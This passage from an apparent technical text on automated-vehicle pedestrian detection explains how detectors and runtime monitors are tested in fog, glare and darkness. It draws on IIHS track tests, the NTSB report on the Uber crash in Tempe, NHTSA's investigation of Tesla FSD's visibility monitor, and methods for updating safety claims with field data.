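0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 0.05 × 20% = 0.72% + 0.10% = 0.82% of foggy encounters

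If the monitor works only half the time, the second term rises to 1% and the total to 1.72%. Thick fog then causes more late detections than thin fog, even though the detector has not changed.

A safety cage like SMIRK's could not serve as this monitor because it examines an object only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the cage has nothing to check. Borg and colleagues first tried feeding whole images to the second network, with promising results for nightfall and heavy fog. They switched to the area around the detected object because the whole-image version could not pick out the cones and spheres they wanted to reject. A vehicle would need a separate monitor for each purpose, and each monitor would need its own tests.

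If the manufacturer has counted late detections in synthetic fog but has no evidence from real fog, it can defend the much narrower claim that, in synthetic daytime fog with visibility of at least 150 metres, the detector is late in at most 0.8% of encounters like those in the test, with 95% confidence. It could then exclude fog from the ODD. But fog can form while the bus is on the road, so the manufacturer would still have to show that the monitor detects it in time for the bus to stop safely.

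## Checking the claims on the track and on the road

A safety case includes predictions about how a vehicle will behave, and a track test or a crash can prove them wrong. In a track test, a real car must use its own camera, tracker and brakes to stop for a dummy, so the test covers every step from image to stop. Road data include conditions that the testers did not think of, but much of what happens on the road goes unrecorded.

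### Braking for a dummy at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tests automatic braking for pedestrians on an unlit track. In one test, an adult dummy crosses in front of a car travelling at 12 or 25 mph. In the other, the dummy stands near the edge of the lane, facing away from a car approaching at 25 or 37 mph. Testers use both low and high beams and award points based on how much the car slows before it reaches the dummy. In the first results, from 2022, four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating.

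In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting and drove three cars towards it at 25 mph. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips, which help drivers see a person, did not make the Honda and the Mazda brake more reliably. The tests don't show which part of the car failed; the detector may have missed the dummy, or the planner may have failed to respond to a correct bounding box. Given SMIRK's trouble with the road worker, the first thing to check may be whether the training images included people in reflective clothing.

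Track tests are expensive, so testers repeat each one only a few times. If a car avoids the dummy in all of five runs, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 45% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Ten runs without a failure still give 26%. The runs also use the same dummy and track, and often take place on the same evening. Scoring by average speed reduction can also hide a failure. A car that stops from 25 mph in four runs and does not brake in the fifth has an average reduction of 20 mph.

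The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a stricter emergency-braking rule in 2024. The car must not touch the dummy in tests at up to about 40 mph, in daylight or darkness. Light vehicles will have to comply from 2029, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so the date and the requirements could still change.

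Euro NCAP, the European consumer-rating programme, has long run pedestrian tests at car speeds of 10 to 60 km/h, some in the dark. In one, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Since 2026, these tests have belonged to a separate "crash avoidance" part of the rating. Like IIHS, Euro NCAP awards points, so a car can score well overall despite a weak result in one scenario.

Crash records can also be used to check claims. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino of IIHS (2022) found that cars with pedestrian braking had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but she found no difference on unlit roads at night. The overall figure is therefore not evidence for a claim about performance in the dark.

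### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done.

The vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped in a little over 30 metres by braking hard. But the software kept reclassifying her, switching between "vehicle", "other" and later "bicycle", and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It did not identify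 her as being on a collision course until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away.

Uber's software then delayed its response for another second, because engineers had added a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. They had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

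An offline test would have caught some of this. If testers had checked only whether the system reported an object where she was, they would have counted most of the approach as a success. If they had also checked the class, they would have counted the wrong labels as errors, but an average over thousands of separate images would not have shown that one object kept changing class. Testers can count these changes in labelled video and report the number per encounter alongside the miss rate.

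A test would have revealed that a class change erased the history only if it played the whole sequence through the connected tracker and path prediction. The one-second delay would have appeared only in a test that included the planner and the brakes. Neither test would have helped if the test set contained nobody pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road. Fog and blur had nothing to do with the failure, so a detector could still have had an excellent score on perturbed images.

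### Monitors that watch the detector

A *runtime monitor* checks the detector's inputs or outputs while the vehicle drives, and signals when the vehicle should not rely on them. Some monitors measure image quality, such as brightness, contrast, blur or how much of the lens is dirty, and raise an alarm when a value passes a limit. Others look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing the image with the training images, or the network's internal activity with the activity those images produced. A monitor can also compare the detector's boxes with the output of the tracker or a radar.

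An image-quality monitor will not raise an alert when a sharp picture shows something the detector has never learned to recognize. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs may not raise an alert in fog if the training data included fog, even though the detector still misses half the pedestrians in it. Neither monitor helps much when the detector misses an ordinary person in an ordinary scene. To catch such misses, the vehicle needs a second source of information about the road.

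### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a monitor for poor camera visibility, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, after four reported crashes.

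On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

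Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA reports that in each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, as with the stopped car in the earlier example that disappears from the planner's input. The monitor either did not detect the degraded state or warned the driver too late.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Its own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the monitor update or which cars had it.

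NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns", but an open investigation is not a finding of defect, and an engineering analysis can end with or without a recall. Nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because the number of miles driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust is not public.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A manufacturer that had tested its detector by distance and visibility would already have those distances. The document does not ask for mileage by visibility, which would be needed to calculate a crash rate for fog.

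Other requests concern the ODD. The letter quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including his claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each one matches the system's design and its test results. If Tesla tells customers that the system works in all conditions, drivers have little reason to expect a limit, and a safety case that excludes thick fog will not reflect how people use the car.

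Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA gave it more time for some of them, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

### How to test a monitor

The July letter is also a good starting point for testing any monitor. It asks how many alarms were right and wrong, how often the monitor was wrongly silent, and where Tesla set its threshold. It also asks how much time passes between the moment an obscurity comes into view, the moment the system recognises it and the moment the driver gets an alert. Three measures follow:

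- missed alarm rate = degraded encounters without an alarm ÷ all degraded encounters
- false alarm rate = normal encounters with an alarm ÷ all normal encounters
- warning time = the time between the alarm and the last moment at which the driver or the vehicle can still avoid a collision.

Testers should label an encounter degraded if the detector no longer finds objects at the distance the vehicle needs, however the image looks to a person. If they judge by appearance instead, they may give a good score to a monitor that responds to harmless haze but misses a low sun that impairs detection.

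If a driver takes three seconds to react to an alert, a car travelling at 90 km/h covers 75 metres before braking begins and another 52 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, or 127 metres in total. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an alarm that sounds when a stopped car comes into view is therefore 27 metres too late. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle is visible.

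False alarms matter because degraded conditions are rare. If they make up 1% of encounters, and the monitor catches 95% of them but also raises an alarm in 2% of normal encounters, about two thirds of its alarms are false. Drivers may learn to ignore the alarms. Developers can respond by raising the alarm threshold or making the alert less noticeable, but both can reduce safety. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and requested any tests of how it affected drivers.

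### A monitor built from fuzzy rules

The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose shows why all the measures should be used together. They ran the detector YOLOv5 on images from BDD100k and described each image by its weather, scene, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. Their software then grouped similar images and learned a rule for each group, such as "if the image resembles a dark, low-contrast city street at night, the detector is unreliable". The rules are *fuzzy*, meaning that an image belongs to a group to a degree between 0 and 1.

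The software found ten groups and judged the detector unreliable in two of them, dark city streets in clear weather and some overcast city streets by day. An engineer can read such rules and exclude the two groups from the ODD, which is an advantage over a neural network that outputs only an alarm.

The researchers also put the remaining eight groups into the ISCaP template and obtained an upper limit of about 0.0005 crashes per frame, or roughly one crash every three minutes at ten frames a second. The real rate would be much lower, because the calculation treats every missed car in the region ahead as a crash, but a limit this loose cannot support a safety claim.

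They then compared their monitor with four others on about 2,300 images inside the new ODD. The table gives the results for hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the region ahead. The first column of figures is calculated from the published scores:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
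| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

The fuzzy monitor raised by far the fewest false alarms, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have caught as many, with no false alarms. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without making the detector much less available.

The other monitors are hardly better. Alarms that go off at random on a given share of images catch about the same share of hazards. Only the neural network clearly did better than that, and it raised an alarm on three out of four images. The test set contained only about 11 hazardous misses for the fuzzy monitor, so its true catch rate could be as high as 24%. The scores also imply slightly different numbers of misses for different monitors, although all should have been tested on the same images. The test scored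 each image separately, so it could not measure warning time.

### Updating a claim with field data

Once vehicles are on the road, a manufacturer can compare its claims with the data the vehicles record. It can also run a new detector in *shadow mode*, where it processes real camera images but does not control the vehicle. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to do this separately for each driving situation, such as rain at night.

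For each situation, the method keeps a count of successes and failures. It starts as if it had already seen one of each, so with *r* people found and *s* missed the estimated detection rate is:

(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

It also reports an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), which is 1 before any data arrive and shrinks with every observation. If the vehicle cannot identify the situation with certainty, the method splits the evidence according to how likely each situation is. For example, when it is 80% likely to be raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

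The team tried this with YOLOv12 on BDD100k's 10,000 labelled validation images, which stand in for field data:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

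A manufacturer that looked only at the first row would not suspect a problem with fog. The estimate in the last row is based on 22 people, so the sensible response is to collect more images of fog at dawn and keep the vehicle out of those conditions in the meantime. A more optimistic or pessimistic starting assumption changes that estimate by only about three percentage points either way.

CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighting each by how often it occurs. The combined detection rate is the same 65%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple total because it also accounts for how little is known about the rare situations.

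Wrong weather labels are a greater danger than the starting assumption. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of the clear daytime observations for fog at dawn. That adds about 42 people to the 22 already counted under fog at dawn and raises the estimated detection rate there from 25% to 51%. By Herd and colleagues' own formula, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03, although they say that such mistakes increase it, which should protect against overconfidence.

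CUBICS gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence. If a detector found 90% of 10,000 pedestrians and a software update lowers that to 60%, the estimate after 1,000 more pedestrians is still 87%. A manufacturer should therefore start a new count for each version. CUBICS also counts a missed child at 10 metres the same as a missed adult in the distance, and it has no entry for situations that nobody defined.

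### Misses that nobody records

Software can find the people a detector missed in BDD100k images by comparing the detector's output with the dataset's labels. A vehicle on the road records what its detector found but has no labels to compare it with, so a miss usually enters the data only if something else reveals it, such as a radar, a driver who brakes or a crash.

Suppose a detector encounters 1,000 pedestrians and misses 100 of them, but the log records only 20 of those misses. The manufacturer sees 900 successes and 20 failures, a miss rate of 2.2% instead of the true 10%. With a hundred times as much driving, the estimate would still be 2.2%, but with much greater statistical confidence.

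The bias can even reverse a comparison, making fog look slightly safer than clear weather. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and the log captures half of those misses, the apparent miss rate is 2.6%. If it misses 20% in fog and the log captures only a tenth of those misses, because the driver cannot see the pedestrians either, the apparent rate is 2.4%.

The Tesla investigation shows that this is a practical problem. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. US rules require manufacturers to report crashes in which driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of impact. By October 2025, the agency had opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request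 ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

Outsiders see even less. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla had blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Nobody outside the company can tell whether an update helped without knowing the version. They also need to know whether the road was within the approved area to tell whether the crash contradicts the safety case or falls outside it.

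A manufacturer can estimate what share of misses its log captures by drawing a random sample of recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong, and having people label every pedestrian in them. If the annotators find 50 misses and the log contains 10 of them, it captures about one miss in five. The sample must be large enough to give a separate figure for each condition, and in thick fog the annotators will again need lidar or another sensor.
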